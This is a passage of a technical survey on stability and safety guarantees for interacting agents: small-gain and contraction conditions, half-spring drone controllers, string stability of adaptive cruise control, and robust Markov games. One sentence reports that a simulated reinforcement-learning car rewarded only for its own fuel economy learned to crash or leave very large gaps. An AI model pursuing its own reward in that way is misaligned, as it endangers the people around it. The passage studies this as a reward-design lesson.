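where u is the disturbance, β shrinks to zero over time, and ϱ grows with the disturbance from a starting value of zero. If ϱ just multiplies the disturbance by a number, that number is the gain. Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025), in *A Lyapunov-Based Small-Gain Theorem for Fixed-Time ISS*, use a stricter version in which β reaches exactly zero by a deadline that doesn't depend on the starting error.

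Suppose that several agents each manage their own backlog of tasks, and let xᵢ be the difference between agent i's backlog and its target. At every step the agent halves this error, a fifth of each other agent's error spills over to it, and outside events add a little more:

xᵢ′ = 0.5xᵢ + 0.2 × (sum of the other agents' errors) + 0.5wᵢ

A spillover of 0.2 at one step leaves 0.1 at the next step, then 0.05, and so on, so a steady error in another agent contributes at most 0.2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.4 times its size. The same sum for outside events gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. The estimate for agent i is therefore

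|xᵢ(t)| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|xᵢ(0)| + 0.4 × (sum of the others' largest errors) + largest |wᵢ|

The agent has a gain of 0.4 from each other agent and a gain of 1 from outside events. Its builder can find these numbers by feeding it artificial inputs, without access to the other agents.

### The small-gain condition

Take two of these agents, both starting with no error. Let X₁ and X₂ be the largest errors they have reached so far, and W₁ and W₂ the largest disturbances. Then

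X₁ ≤ 0.4X₂ + W₁ and X₂ ≤ 0.4X₁ + W₂

Each estimate includes the other agent's error, so neither is a bound yet. Substituting the second into the first gives X₁ ≤ 0.16X₁ + W₁ + 0.4W₂, so X₁ ≤ (W₁ + 0.4W₂)/0.84. If both disturbances have size 1, neither error exceeds 1.67. We can solve for X₁ in this way because the product of the two gains, 0.16, is less than 1. This requirement is the small-gain condition for two agents, and it means that an influence must shrink as it travels to the other agent and back.

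The test for boundedness depends only on the product of the two gains. If agent 2 affects agent 1 with gain 2, and agent 1 affects agent 2 with gain 0.4, the product is 0.8 and the pair is still bounded. The bounds are loose, though, at 15 for agent 1 and 7 for agent 2.

For a larger network, put the gains in a matrix Γ, whose entry in row i and column j is the gain from agent j to agent i. The diagonal is zero. Writing x for the list of largest errors and w for the list of largest disturbances, the estimates become

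x ≤ Γx + w, entry by entry

Substituting this inequality into itself k − 1 times gives x ≤ Γᵏx + (I + Γ + … + Γᵏ⁻¹)w, where I is the identity matrix. What happens to Γᵏ depends on the spectral radius of Γ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If the spectral radius is below 1, Γᵏ shrinks to zero, so influence dies out as it circulates, and the sum converges to leave

x ≤ (I − Γ)⁻¹w

When every pair of agents influences each other with gain 0.4, the spectral radius is 0.4(N − 1) for N agents.

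| Agents | Spectral radius | Bound on each error when every disturbance has size 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | none |

A disturbance to one agent can also affect the others. If a disturbance of size 1 hits only one of the three agents, the bound is 2.14 for that agent and 1.43 for each of the other two.

Counting copies was enough for the three copies of a safe agent described earlier. The matrix test also covers agents that all differ, but it is sensitive to errors in the gains when the spectral radius is close to 1. If three agents had gains of 0.4 in testing and these rise to 0.45 after deployment, the bound doubles to 10, and if they rise to 0.5, there is no bound.

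If every agent in a large group affects every other, each must react very weakly. For 100 agents with equal gains, each gain has to be below about 0.01. An alternative is to restrict which agents can affect which others, because the spectral radius of a matrix of gains never exceeds its largest row sum. If each agent responds to only two others, with a gain of 0.4 for each, the row sums are 0.8 and the bound of 5 holds for any number of agents.

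### What a failed test means

Gains measure the size of an influence but not its direction. In the backlog example, all the spillovers push the same way, so if the four agents start with equal errors, each error grows by a factor of 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1 at every step, without limit.

Now reverse the sign, so that a backlog at one agent draws work away from the others:

xᵢ′ = 0.5xᵢ − 0.2 × (sum of the other agents' errors) + 0.5wᵢ

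All the gains are still 0.4, so the test again fails for four agents, but this system is stable. Each step multiplies the part of the error that all four agents share by 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the differences between their errors by 0.7. If the errors start at zero, none exceeds 2.27 times the largest disturbance. The system remains stable with up to eight agents.

A failed test therefore removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that anything will go wrong. But if a designer knows only that four agents have gains of up to 0.4, no test can provide the guarantee, because the population whose errors grow also fits that description. A tighter bound requires more information about the agents, such as the direction in which they react.

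### Contraction

The ISS estimate measures errors from a known target, but when agents respond to one another's choices, it may not be clear in advance where they will settle. Contraction deals with this case. A map is a contraction if it brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor. On a complete space (one without gaps), a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated applications of the map converge to it from any starting point.

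Suppose two firms each set tomorrow's price to 10 plus 0.4 times the other's price today. If both prices start at zero, they go to 10, 14, 15.6 and 16.24, and approach 16.67. If the firms had started from different prices, the gap between the two price paths would be multiplied by a factor of 0.4 each day. With three firms that each add 0.4 times both competitors' prices, the factor is 0.8 and prices settle at 50. With four firms, the factor is 1.2 and prices rise forever.

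Contraction also limits the effect of distribution shift. Suppose a map brings points closer by a factor q, and some change in conditions alters its output by at most ε. The distance d between the old and new fixed points then satisfies d ≤ qd + ε, so it is at most ε/(1 − q). If a cost increase raises the 10 in the pricing rule to 11, prices rise by 1.67 with two firms and by 5 with three, the same factors as in the table above. (A later section applies the same reasoning to agents that retrain on data they have influenced.)

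A spectral radius below 1 guarantees contraction if each agent's error is measured in suitable units. For example, if a change of 1 in the second agent moves the first by 2, and a change of 1 in the first moves the second by 0.4, the gain of 2 looks like expansion. Making the unit for the first agent 2.24 times larger changes both gains to 0.894.

Real reactions are often not proportional. For two agents with gain functions γ₁ and γ₂, Tang and colleagues require that

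γ₁(γ₂(s)) < s for every s > 0

For example, if γ₁ squares its input and γ₂ takes half the square root, an influence s returns as s/4, and the condition holds. Tang and colleagues apply their theorem to agents that search for a Nash equilibrium while their actions drive a physical system. Methods for this problem often assume that the physical system settles much faster than the agents adjust. The small-gain condition removes the need for that assumption, but their result covers only potential games, in which a single function tracks what every agent gains by changing its action.

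### From stability to safety

Stability keeps a system near a target, whereas many safety rules only forbid certain states. A drone, for example, may fly anywhere as long as it doesn't hit something. Wang, Liu and Jiang (2026) prove a small-gain theorem for such rules in *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*.

They describe each rule by a safety indicator function h, which is positive when there is room to spare, zero at a chosen boundary, and negative beyond it. For a drone, h could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. A system has input-to-state safety if h can fall below zero only by an amount that depends on the starting state, the disturbances and a fixed allowance. In a network, the other indicators matter as well:

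hᵢ(t) ≥ min{ effect of the start, γᵢⱼ(lowest hⱼ so far) for each j, effect of disturbances, cᵢ }

Every term on the right is zero or negative. The effect of the initial state fades with time, cᵢ is the fixed allowance, and the gain function γᵢⱼ describes how far a shortfall in hⱼ can lower hᵢ.

The theorem requires a condition on every simple cycle, a route through the network that returns to its starting point without visiting any other point twice. Following the gains around the cycle, a shortfall must come back smaller:

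γ₁₂(γ₂₃(… γᵣ₁(s))) > s for every s < 0

If every gain is 0.8, for example, a shortfall of −1 returns as −0.64 after a cycle of two and as −0.51 after a cycle of three. If every cycle shrinks the shortfall, the whole network has input-to-state safety. A network of ten indicators that all affect one another has more than a million simple cycles, but there is no need to check each one if every individual gain shrinks the shortfall, because every cycle then does too.

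This condition applies only to negative values of h. When h is positive, an agent has no shortfall to pass on, so γᵢⱼ is zero however strongly the agents might otherwise influence one another. Wang and colleagues contrast this with some earlier theorems, which also required influence to shrink when h was positive. Their version suits safety mechanisms that act only when an agent gets too close to a boundary.

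### Half-spring controllers

One such mechanism is the "half-spring" controller, which earlier researchers had tested on flocks of drones without a general proof of safety. Each agent moves at a commanded velocity. When an agent comes within a set distance of an obstacle or another agent, the controller also pushes it away, like a spring that resists compression but never pulls. The size of the push is how far inside the set distance the agent is, multiplied by kₛ for obstacles and by kₛλ for other agents, where λ is less than 1.

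An agent backing away from an obstacle can crowd a neighbour, which then backs into another obstacle. Pushes from several neighbours also add up, whereas the theorem uses only the largest influence. The proof therefore bounds a sum of N + 1 terms by N + 1 times the largest, which requires λ < 1/(N + 1). For three agents the limit is 0.25, and Wang and colleagues chose λ = 0.2, which makes the gain between agents about 0.89.

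In a 100-second simulation, one agent headed for a destination among ten obstacles while two others tried to keep formation with it. Commanded speeds were at most 0.3 and disturbances at most 0.12. The agents had to stay at least 0.5 from every obstacle and 0.1 from one another. For these values, the theorem requires kₛ above about 8.7. The agents kept all the required distances with kₛ = 9 but came too close to obstacles with kₛ = 0.3.

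The failed run shows that kₛ needs some lower limit, but not that the limit has to be 8.7. With kₛ = 0.3, the push at the minimum distance from an obstacle is only 0.22, so even a lone agent commanded straight at the obstacle at a speed of 0.3 would break the rule. The run therefore does not isolate a failure caused by interaction. A lone agent would need kₛ of about 0.56 to withstand the largest command and disturbance together. The simulations don't test values between 0.56 and 8.7.

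The guarantee also requires wider gaps between obstacles as the number of agents, N, grows. Obstacles must be more than 2dₒ + 2(N + 1)dₐ apart, where dₒ and dₐ are the minimum distances from obstacles and from other agents. In the simulation, this threshold was 1.8 and the closest obstacles were 2.5 apart. Thirty agents of the same kind would need gaps of more than 7.2. The theorem assumes that obstacles stand still, that agents can change velocity instantly, and that every agent runs this controller with the same settings. The last assumption is reasonable for one operator's fleet but hard to enforce when different companies share a space.

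### Braking along a line of cars

Road traffic has provided the most direct field tests of gains between separately built agents. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) adjusts a car's speed based on the distance and speed of the car ahead. In a single lane, each car responds only to the one in front, so there are no cycles, the spectral radius of Γ is zero, and the small-gain condition always holds. But the bound can still grow with every car. For example, a gain of 1.2 per car multiplies a disturbance by 6.2 after ten cars and by 38 after twenty.

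Traffic engineers therefore require string stability, which means that disturbances do not grow as they pass along the line. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give a condition for it. Near steady driving, a car's acceleration is approximately

a × (change in gap) + b × (change in own speed) + c × (change in speed of the car ahead)

A single car settles behind a steady leader if a > 0 and b < 0. A line of cars is string stable only if b² − c² ≥ 2a also holds. In a simple model where the driver aims for a time gap T and takes a time τ to adjust speed, the second condition requires T to be at least twice τ.

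A car with T = 1.2 seconds and τ = 1 second passes the test for a single car but fails the test for a line of cars. It amplifies an oscillation with a period of about 11 seconds by roughly 9%, so twenty such cars in a row would amplify it 5.7 times.

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. Each test car used adaptive cruise control to follow a lead car through planned speed changes. The researchers used data from over 1,200 miles of driving to fit a model of each car at its shortest and longest following distances. All fourteen fitted models were string unstable. Even ignoring the cars' sensor delays, none reaches half the value of b² − c² that the condition requires.

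Gunter and colleagues then put seven identical cars behind a computer-controlled leader, with ACC at the shortest following setting. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one before, and the last had slowed by 25 mph when its ACC switched off and the driver had to take over. If every car amplified the disturbance equally, the gain was about 1.23 per car, so the first follower would have slowed by only 1.4 mph more than the leader.

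The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 34 mph. The gain estimated from ordinary driving was therefore too low for the conditions that the cars created together. This is a problem for any bound built from measured gains, because those gains must hold for the disturbances the group itself produces.

Later tests mostly gave the same result. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, researchers found string instability in five cars from four manufacturers at the AstaZero track in Sweden, where the ACC systems took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react. Researchers also found it in ten cars at the ZalaZONE track in Hungary. In a test of seven cars over almost 500 kilometres of public road, lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers who favour a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the systems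 slow to respond.

The evidence is less clear on how much longer time gaps help and whether people do better than ACC. One analysis in the review found that longer gaps promoted string stability. Gunter and colleagues found instability even at the longest settings, though disturbances usually grew more slowly there. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) estimated gains from the Swedish and Hungarian tests, and 87.5% of those for manual driving were below 1, which suggests that people did better than ACC. But in another experiment, 22 human drivers on a circular track produced a traffic jam with no outside cause.

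Communication between cars can reduce the gain. In one test that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, four cars that were string unstable with ordinary ACC were string stable when they exchanged data. Cars that exchange data can react to a leader's braking before the distance between cars changes, but manufacturers have to agree on what to share.

### A hundred controlled cars on a highway

Adding a few members that absorb disturbances can also stabilise a group. On a circular track, a disturbance comes back to where it started, so whether it grows depends on the product of the gains around the circle. If twenty drivers each amplified a disturbance by 5%, adding one car with a gain below about 0.38 would bring the product under 1. In a 2018 experiment with 21 vehicles on a ring, a single controlled car smoothed out stop-and-go waves.

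*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to do this in real traffic. In November 2022, the team put up to 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. A neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, adjusted the speed and gap settings of each car's own ACC. The cars didn't communicate with one another, but a central server sent them target speeds based on traffic further ahead. A system of 276 cameras recorded every vehicle along 4.2 miles of road.

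The training history shows that one agent's performance can differ from the group's. When the researchers rewarded a simulated car for its own fuel economy, it learned to crash or to leave very large gaps. Versions that did save their own fuel did not improve the traffic as a whole. After the researchers changed the reward to include the 24 human-driven cars behind it, the crashes stopped and the group's fuel economy rose by 20%. The version used on the road improved fuel economy by 9.1% in a simulation based on recorded congestion, with 4% of the cars controlled.

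On the highway, drivers close behind a controlled car had steadier speeds and used less fuel than those further back. In slower traffic on the final day, an index of the combined spread of speeds and accelerations was 29% lower within 300 metres of a controlled car (10.23) than between 300 and 600 metres away (14.40). Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) found in the same trial that a single controlled car in one of four lanes reduced oscillations (*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*).

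These results are encouraging but do not establish a causal effect of known size. Jang and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and point out that nobody can know how traffic would have moved without the controlled cars. Comparing days doesn't solve this, because traffic varied too much and bad weather kept the cars off the road on the second day. Average speeds were also lower close behind the controlled cars, so slower driving may explain some of the fuel saving. The researchers did not measure gains, so the trial cannot be used to bound what a different mix of cars would do.

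A model of cars in a line would miss the central server, which calculates target speeds from average traffic speeds. These averages arrive about three minutes late, and the controlled cars themselves affect them. This feedback creates cycles in a network that otherwise has none, so an analysis would need to treat the server as another member with its own gains. The server can also fail for every car at once. Jang and colleagues report that on the fourth day it responded slowly or not at all while more than 80 controlled cars were on the road.

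## Robust Markov games: planning for changed dynamics

Gain conditions depend only on how strongly each agent reacts, so they apply whatever the agents' objectives are. A designer who knows those objectives and has a model of the shared system can also calculate policies that allow for errors in the model. The standard framework for this is the robust Markov game, in which each agent judges a joint policy by its worst return, the lowest expected total reward the agent could receive under any transition probabilities in an ambiguity set around the nominal model.

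Small errors in a model can matter a great deal in games. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, describe a game between a fisherman and law enforcement where changing one parameter from 0.049 to 0.051 moves the equilibrium from a revoked licence to no punishment at all. (A later section covers such jumps.)

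### The robust backup

In an ordinary Markov game, one finds the value of a policy by working backwards from the last step. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, and this average is called the backup. A robust backup replaces it with the lowest average that the ambiguity set allows:

T(p, u) = min of Σ q(x′)u(x′), over all distributions q within distance ρ of p

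Here p is the nominal distribution of the next state x′, u(x′) is the total future reward expected from x′, and ρ is the radius of the ambiguity set.

For total-variation distance, the worst case is easy to find. The adversary moves probability ρ from the best next states to the worst state in the whole system, even if that state has probability zero under the nominal model. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be worth 10 or 5, and the worst state anywhere is worth 0. The ordinary backup is 7.5. With a radius of ρ = 0.1, the robust backup is 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5.

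Agent i's robust value at step h then satisfies

Vᵢ,ₕ(x) = average, over joint actions a drawn from π, of rᵢ(x, a) + Tᵢ(P⁰(· | x, a), Vᵢ,ₕ₊₁)

where rᵢ is the agent's reward, P⁰ is the nominal transition rule, and Tᵢ uses the agent's own radius ρᵢ.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step while a system works and 0 forever after it fails. Under the nominal model, the system never fails, so ten steps are worth 10. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can cause a 10% risk of failure at every transition, and the robust value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ = 6.51.

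This backward calculation relies on rectangularity, which means that the adversary chooses the worst case separately for each step, state and joint action, so damage in one place doesn't limit damage elsewhere. Rectangular sets can therefore be too cautious. If the designer knew that a fault could affect only one of the nine transitions, the lowest value would be 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, but a rectangular set can't represent that restriction. However, robust planning without rectangularity can be NP-hard even for one agent, as Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*.

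### Four kinds of ambiguity set

Total variation is only one way to measure how far the dynamics have changed. A contamination set contains every mixture that keeps a share 1 − R of the nominal distribution and replaces the rest with any distribution at all. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ q log(q/p), and chi-squared divergence is Σ (q − p)²/p, where p is the nominal distribution and q the changed one. For a next state that is either "working" or "failed", a radius or level of 0.1 allows the following failure probabilities:

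| Ambiguity set | Nominal risk 0% | Nominal risk 1% | Nominal risk 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 10% | 11% | 30% |
| Contamination | 10% | 10.9% | 28% |
| KL | 0% | 8.1% | 39.5% |
| Chi-squared | 0% | 4.1% | 32.6% |

Radii are not comparable between sets, because the same number means something different for each. The most important difference for safety is in the first column. Total-variation and contamination sets allow events that the nominal model rules out, but KL and chi-squared sets never do, so the latter offer no protection against a kind of failure that nobody has observed.

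Every contamination set lies inside the total-variation set with the same radius, but the total-variation set also lets the adversary remove good outcomes entirely. If a failed system has a 5% chance of recovering at each step, a total-variation set of radius 0.1 includes the case where it never recovers, while a contamination set of radius 0.1 leaves at least a 4.5% chance of recovery at each step.

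### What a robust equilibrium promises

A robust Nash equilibrium and a robust CCE use the earlier definitions, with each agent's robust value in place of its expected total reward. No agent can raise its worst-case value by changing only its own policy or, for a CCE, by committing in advance to ignore its recommendations. In an ε-robust equilibrium of either kind, no agent can gain more than ε by doing so.

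If the dynamics change but stay within agent i's ambiguity set, and every agent keeps to its policy, then agent i's expected total reward is at least its robust value. This bound applies only to the expected reward, so the total reward in a single run can still fall below it.

The incentive guarantee covers only worst-case values, so an agent may still gain by deviating under the dynamics that actually occur. Suppose an agent can take 0.6 immediately or gamble on reaching a state worth 1, with a nominal probability of 0.65. With a total-variation radius of 0.1, the gamble has a worst-case value of 0.55, so the robust choice is to take 0.6. If the true probability turns out to be 0.75, the agent would gain 0.15 by switching to the gamble. An agent that learns the new dynamics may therefore abandon its part of the equilibrium, and the other agents' floors are then no longer guaranteed.

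### Existence and computation

When the game has a fixed number of steps and finitely many states and actions, a robust Nash equilibrium always exists. At the last step, the agents play a one-shot game in each state, and each of these games has a Nash equilibrium. Robust backups use the equilibrium values to define the one-shot games at the step before, and the same argument repeats back to the first step. Every robust Nash equilibrium is also a robust CCE, so a robust CCE always exists.

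Computing an ordinary Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, except in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Robustness generally removes this exception. Shi and colleagues explain that the worst-case change to the dynamics may differ between the two players, so their worst-case values no longer add up to zero. McMahan and colleagues proved in 2024 that computing a robust Nash equilibrium can be PPAD-hard even for two-player zero-sum games, in their case with uncertain rewards, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. A robust CCE is easier to compute because its conditions at each state are linear inequalities, which a standard linear program can solve.

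Contamination sets keep zero-sum games tractable. The backup for such a set is

T(p, u) = (1 − R) × (ordinary backup) + R × (lowest value of u)

The last term does not depend on what the agents do at the current step, so the two players' interests remain directly opposed. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) uses this kind of set and gives a method that finds robust Nash equilibria for two-player zero-sum games.

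The formula also shows a weakness of contamination sets. Apart from a constant, the formula is an ordinary backup that discounts the future by a factor of 1 − R, so raising R makes the agents more short-sighted but never leads them to choose an action because its results are harder to disrupt.

### Why averaging first gives the wrong answer

Agents usually have to estimate the nominal probabilities from samples. Robustness makes this harder when other agents act at random. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) shows this with a small example. The next state is worth either 0 or 1 to an agent whose total-variation radius is 1/2. Two joint actions are equally likely, for instance because another agent tosses a coin. One leads with certainty to the state worth 0, and the other to the state worth 1.

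- For the joint action that leads to 0, the robust backup is 0, since no change could make things worse.
- For the joint action that leads to 1, the adversary can move half the probability to the bad state, so the robust backup is 1/2.
- The average of these two backups is 1/4, which is the correct value in a robust Markov game.
- Averaging the distributions first gives each state a probability of 1/2. The adversary can then move all the probability of the good state to the bad one, so the backup is 0.

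The answers differ because the adversary has a separate allowance for each joint action, and its allowance for the joint action that already leads to 0 has no effect. Averaging the distributions first would let the adversary use its full allowance against the good outcome.

Standard methods for large games avoid listing every joint action by having each agent record only its own action and the next state, treating the other agents as part of the environment. Averaging these records gives the correct expected payoff in an ordinary game, but in one robust game it gives 0 instead of 1/4.

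Recording the joint action as well doesn't solve the problem if the agent sees only one next state at a time. A method that converts each observed state into a payoff estimate must assign 0 to the bad state and 1/2 to the good state to be right on average when either state is certain. For a third joint action that leads to each state with probability 1/2, these estimates would average 1/4, but the true robust backup is 0. No rule based on a single next state, which is the kind most standard methods depend on, can be right on average in all three cases.

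Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the next-state distribution for every joint action at every state and step. Wang instead collects a batch of samples for one joint action at a time:

1. At a given state and step, the agents draw a joint action from their current strategies.
2. A simulator returns n possible next states for that joint action.
3. Each agent calculates the robust backup of the batch, using its own radius and its own values for the states.
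4. Each agent adjusts the probability of the action it played, according to how well that action did.

Repeating these rounds gives each agent low regret, so the record of joint play approaches a CCE for that state and step. The method then moves back one step and starts again.

Larger batches reduce the error but don't remove it. For the joint action with equal probabilities, the correct value is 0, but the estimate averages 0.25 with a batch of one and about 0.02 with a batch of 100. Wang proves that the average error is at most the range of u divided by 2√n, however many states the system has.

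### How much data the agents need

The two methods use different amounts of data. Let S be the number of states, H the number of steps, Aᵢ the number of actions available to agent i, and A* the largest of these action counts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of simulator samples that guarantees an ε-robust CCE is

- Shi and colleagues: S × H³ × D × (A₁ × A₂ × … × A_N) / ε²
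- Wang: S × H⁵ × D⁴ × A* / ε⁴

where D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ, for the agent with the smallest radius. D appears because robustness shortens the effective horizon. In the earlier example with a 10% risk of failure per step, the robust value could never exceed 10, however long the system ran. For the same reason, Shi and colleagues find that robust equilibria need no more data than ordinary ones under their sampling method, and sometimes need less.

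For agents with five actions each, ten steps, a radius of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.5, the formulas give:

| Agents | Samples per state, Shi and colleagues | Samples per state, Wang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 3.9 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |

With ten agents, Wang's formula gives about a fifth as many samples as the older formula. But Wang's requirement grows faster as the target accuracy becomes stricter, and at an accuracy of 0.2 the older formula gives the smaller number for ten agents. With 20 agents, Wang's formula has a clear advantage.

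The table leaves out constant factors, which can be large. For ten agents, 100 states and 95% confidence, the settings in Wang's theorem require about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ samples per state, roughly 3,000 times the figure in the table. Shi and colleagues don't give a value for their constant, so the number of agents at which the newer method becomes better is unknown. Both results are best read as describing how the number of samples grows. They give numbers that are enough even for the hardest games, and a particular game may need far fewer.

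Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with A* rather than with the product of the action counts. The bound holds for horizons of at least 12 steps and sampling plans that don't adapt to earlier results. Wang's method matches the bound's dependence on S and A*, but not its dependence on the horizon or the accuracy.

A different ambiguity set can reduce the requirement further. With contamination sets, Jiao and Li's formula grows with the sum of the action counts and gives 2 × 10⁶ samples per state for the ten agents. A 2025 method by Shi and co-authors draws a total-variation set around the distribution averaged over the other agents' actions, and its formula gives 8 × 10⁹. In the coin-toss example, Shi's method would define the correct value as 0, so it solves a more pessimistic problem than the original.

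All of these methods need a simulator that can return a next state for any state and joint action. A single company that runs a fleet of robots might have one. Competing firms would need to agree on a shared simulator and on who runs the calculation.

### Learning without a simulator

Agents that learn online, by acting in the nominal environment, can't choose which situations to sample, and with total-variation sets the worst case may involve states they never visit. A warehouse robot can't learn how to handle a blocked corridor if none is ever blocked during training. Farhat and colleagues construct a game in which this makes learning impossible. For every algorithm, the average amount some agent could gain by deviating stays above a fixed level, however many episodes the agents play.

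They solve this by assuming that each agent has failure states that give no reward and that the system never leaves. The agent then doesn't have to visit the worst state to learn its value. With this assumption, their online algorithm needs about as many samples as the simulator method of Shi and colleagues. KL sets don't need the assumption, because they exclude events that never occur in training. However, the sample bound for KL sets contains a factor of e to the power 2H², which is about 7 × 10⁸⁶ when H is ten steps. Farhat and colleagues note that this factor can be replaced with one that depends on the smallest nonzero transition probability.

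Farhat and colleagues also argued that growth with the number of joint actions may be inevitable, since agents need to know the whole model to find its worst case. Wang's result shows that this growth is avoidable for robust CCE when a simulator is available. The lower bound that Farhat and colleagues offered as evidence concerns robust Nash equilibria, which can require exponentially many samples even in ordinary games. Whether online agents can avoid this growth for robust CCE with standard total-variation sets remains open.

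### Systems that run indefinitely

For a system with no natural end, the long-run average reward per step is often a better measure than the total reward. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, prove that under this measure a robust Nash equilibrium with policies that don't change over time may not exist. Their counterexample has two players with opposed interests, three states and two actions.

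Small risks can have large effects in the long run. If failure is permanent, any positive risk of failure per step makes eventual failure certain, and the average reward falls to 0. A total-variation radius of 0.001 therefore has the same effect on the average reward as a radius of 0.1.

Roch and Wang restore existence by assuming that the system can get from every state to every other, under every joint policy and every change the ambiguity set allows. They also prove existence under a weaker condition, where an agent needs only some policy that connects the states. The stronger condition limits the radius of the ambiguity set. If a failed system recovers with probability 0.05 per step, a total-variation radius of 0.05 lets the adversary prevent recovery. The stronger condition also rules out the permanent failure states that Farhat and colleagues rely on for online learning, so the two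 sets of results can't simply be combined.

Even when an equilibrium exists, it may be hard to reach. One of Roch and Wang's algorithms converges to a robust Nash equilibrium, but it requires extra assumptions about the game and the solution of a Nash problem at every iteration. Their other algorithm needs neither, but it may stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium.

### Systems with too many states to list

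The bounds above grow with the number of states, so they are impractical for most real systems. Function approximation replaces a table of values with a formula or neural network that estimates the value of any state.

*Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (Zheng and Lin, 2025) assumes that every transition distribution is a weighted average of d unknown distributions, with known weights. The adversary can change each of the d distributions separately, within a total-variation radius. The amount of data needed then depends on d, not on the number of states. The method also assumes that the worst state is worth zero, for the same reason as before, and that the weights vary enough across states and actions for the agents to tell the d distributions apart.

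In a simulated two-player game with five states, Zheng and Lin's method earned clearly more than a non-robust one as the risk of failure rose above its training level. In both their analysis and Wang's bound, the least cautious agent can determine how much data everyone needs. For example, if one agent in a 100-step game lowers its radius from 0.1 to 0.01, D rises from 10 to 100 and Wang's bound grows 10,000-fold.

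*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) allows neural networks and covers total-variation, KL and chi-squared uncertainty sets. Its guarantee depends on how well errors on past data predict errors in future play, instead of on the number of states and joint actions. The main condition is that if the network can represent a function, it can also represent that function's robust backup. This is hard to check for a real network.

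The method can learn from little data but still be impractical to run, because in every episode it fits a value function for each deterministic joint policy. Two agents with two actions each, in a game with three states and three steps, have 262,144 such policies.

### Choosing the radius

None of the theorems says how large the radius should be, and the guarantee depends heavily on it. In the ten-step example, the robust value is 9.56 for a radius of 0.01, 6.51 for 0.1 and 2.00 for 0.5. If the designer picks 0.1 and the true risk of failure is 12% per step, the expected reward is 6.01, which is below the promised floor but not far below. (A later section covers estimating a radius from data.)

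A radius can also cover some changes in the population of agents. If a newcomer has at most a 10% chance of interfering at each step, a total-variation radius of 0.1 covers anything it might do. But if a third copy joins the two error-correcting agents from the first section, the next error changes from −0.6x to −1.4x every time, which is a total-variation distance of 1, the maximum. A radius of 1 would cover the change, but it would also make every action's backup equal to the value of the worst state, so the agents would have no basis for planning ahead.

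### Different worst cases for different agents

Each agent's worst-case value may come from a different change in the dynamics. Suppose the next state gives a reward of 1 to one of two agents and nothing to the other, and under the nominal dynamics each agent is equally likely to receive it. With a total-variation radius of 0.1, each agent's worst-case value is 0.4. The two values add up to 0.8, although the agents always receive 1 between them.

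The sum of the floors is therefore a valid but sometimes loose lower bound on the group's total reward. A designer who cares about the total should apply the robust backup to the total itself, which gives 1 here. The same applies to any quantity that depends on the whole group, such as the load on a shared network.

### Incentives are not safety

A robust equilibrium can be dangerous for everyone. Suppose that two agents share a server, and each chooses to work carefully or fast. Careful work pays 0.2 immediately and fast work pays 0.5. Each agent receives another 1 at the next step unless the server crashes. The nominal risk of a crash is 0 if both are careful, 20% if one is fast, and 40% if both are. With a total-variation radius of 0.1, each risk can rise by ten percentage points, and an agent's worst-case values are:

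| | Other agent careful | Other agent fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Fast | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Working fast is better for each agent whatever the other does. The only robust equilibrium, whether Nash or CCE, is for both to work fast, with a crash risk of up to 50%. If both were careful, the risk would be at most 10% and both would have higher worst-case values.

Making the agents more cautious about the dynamics doesn't help. Raising the radius to 0.3 lowers every number in the table by 0.2, so working fast is still better by 0.1. The agents already plan for a less reliable server, but neither bears the loss that its choice causes the other.

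The designer can still use the robust backup to bound the probability of a crash, by tracking that probability instead of the reward. For a fixed joint policy, this gives the highest crash probability that the ambiguity set allows. If the agents might deviate, the calculation also has to assume the worst joint action, as Baheri and Wei's filter does for the tool calls of a single agent. In this example, the bound would be 50%. To lower it, the designer has to block fast work or make it less attractive. A penalty of more than 0.1 for working fast would make careful work the better choice for both agents.

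## Allowing for errors about what other agents will do

A robust Markov game allows for changed dynamics but still assumes that the other agents follow their equilibrium policies. This assumption is often less reliable than the one about the dynamics. Another company's agent may have a different objective from the one its competitors guessed, or may behave differently after an update.

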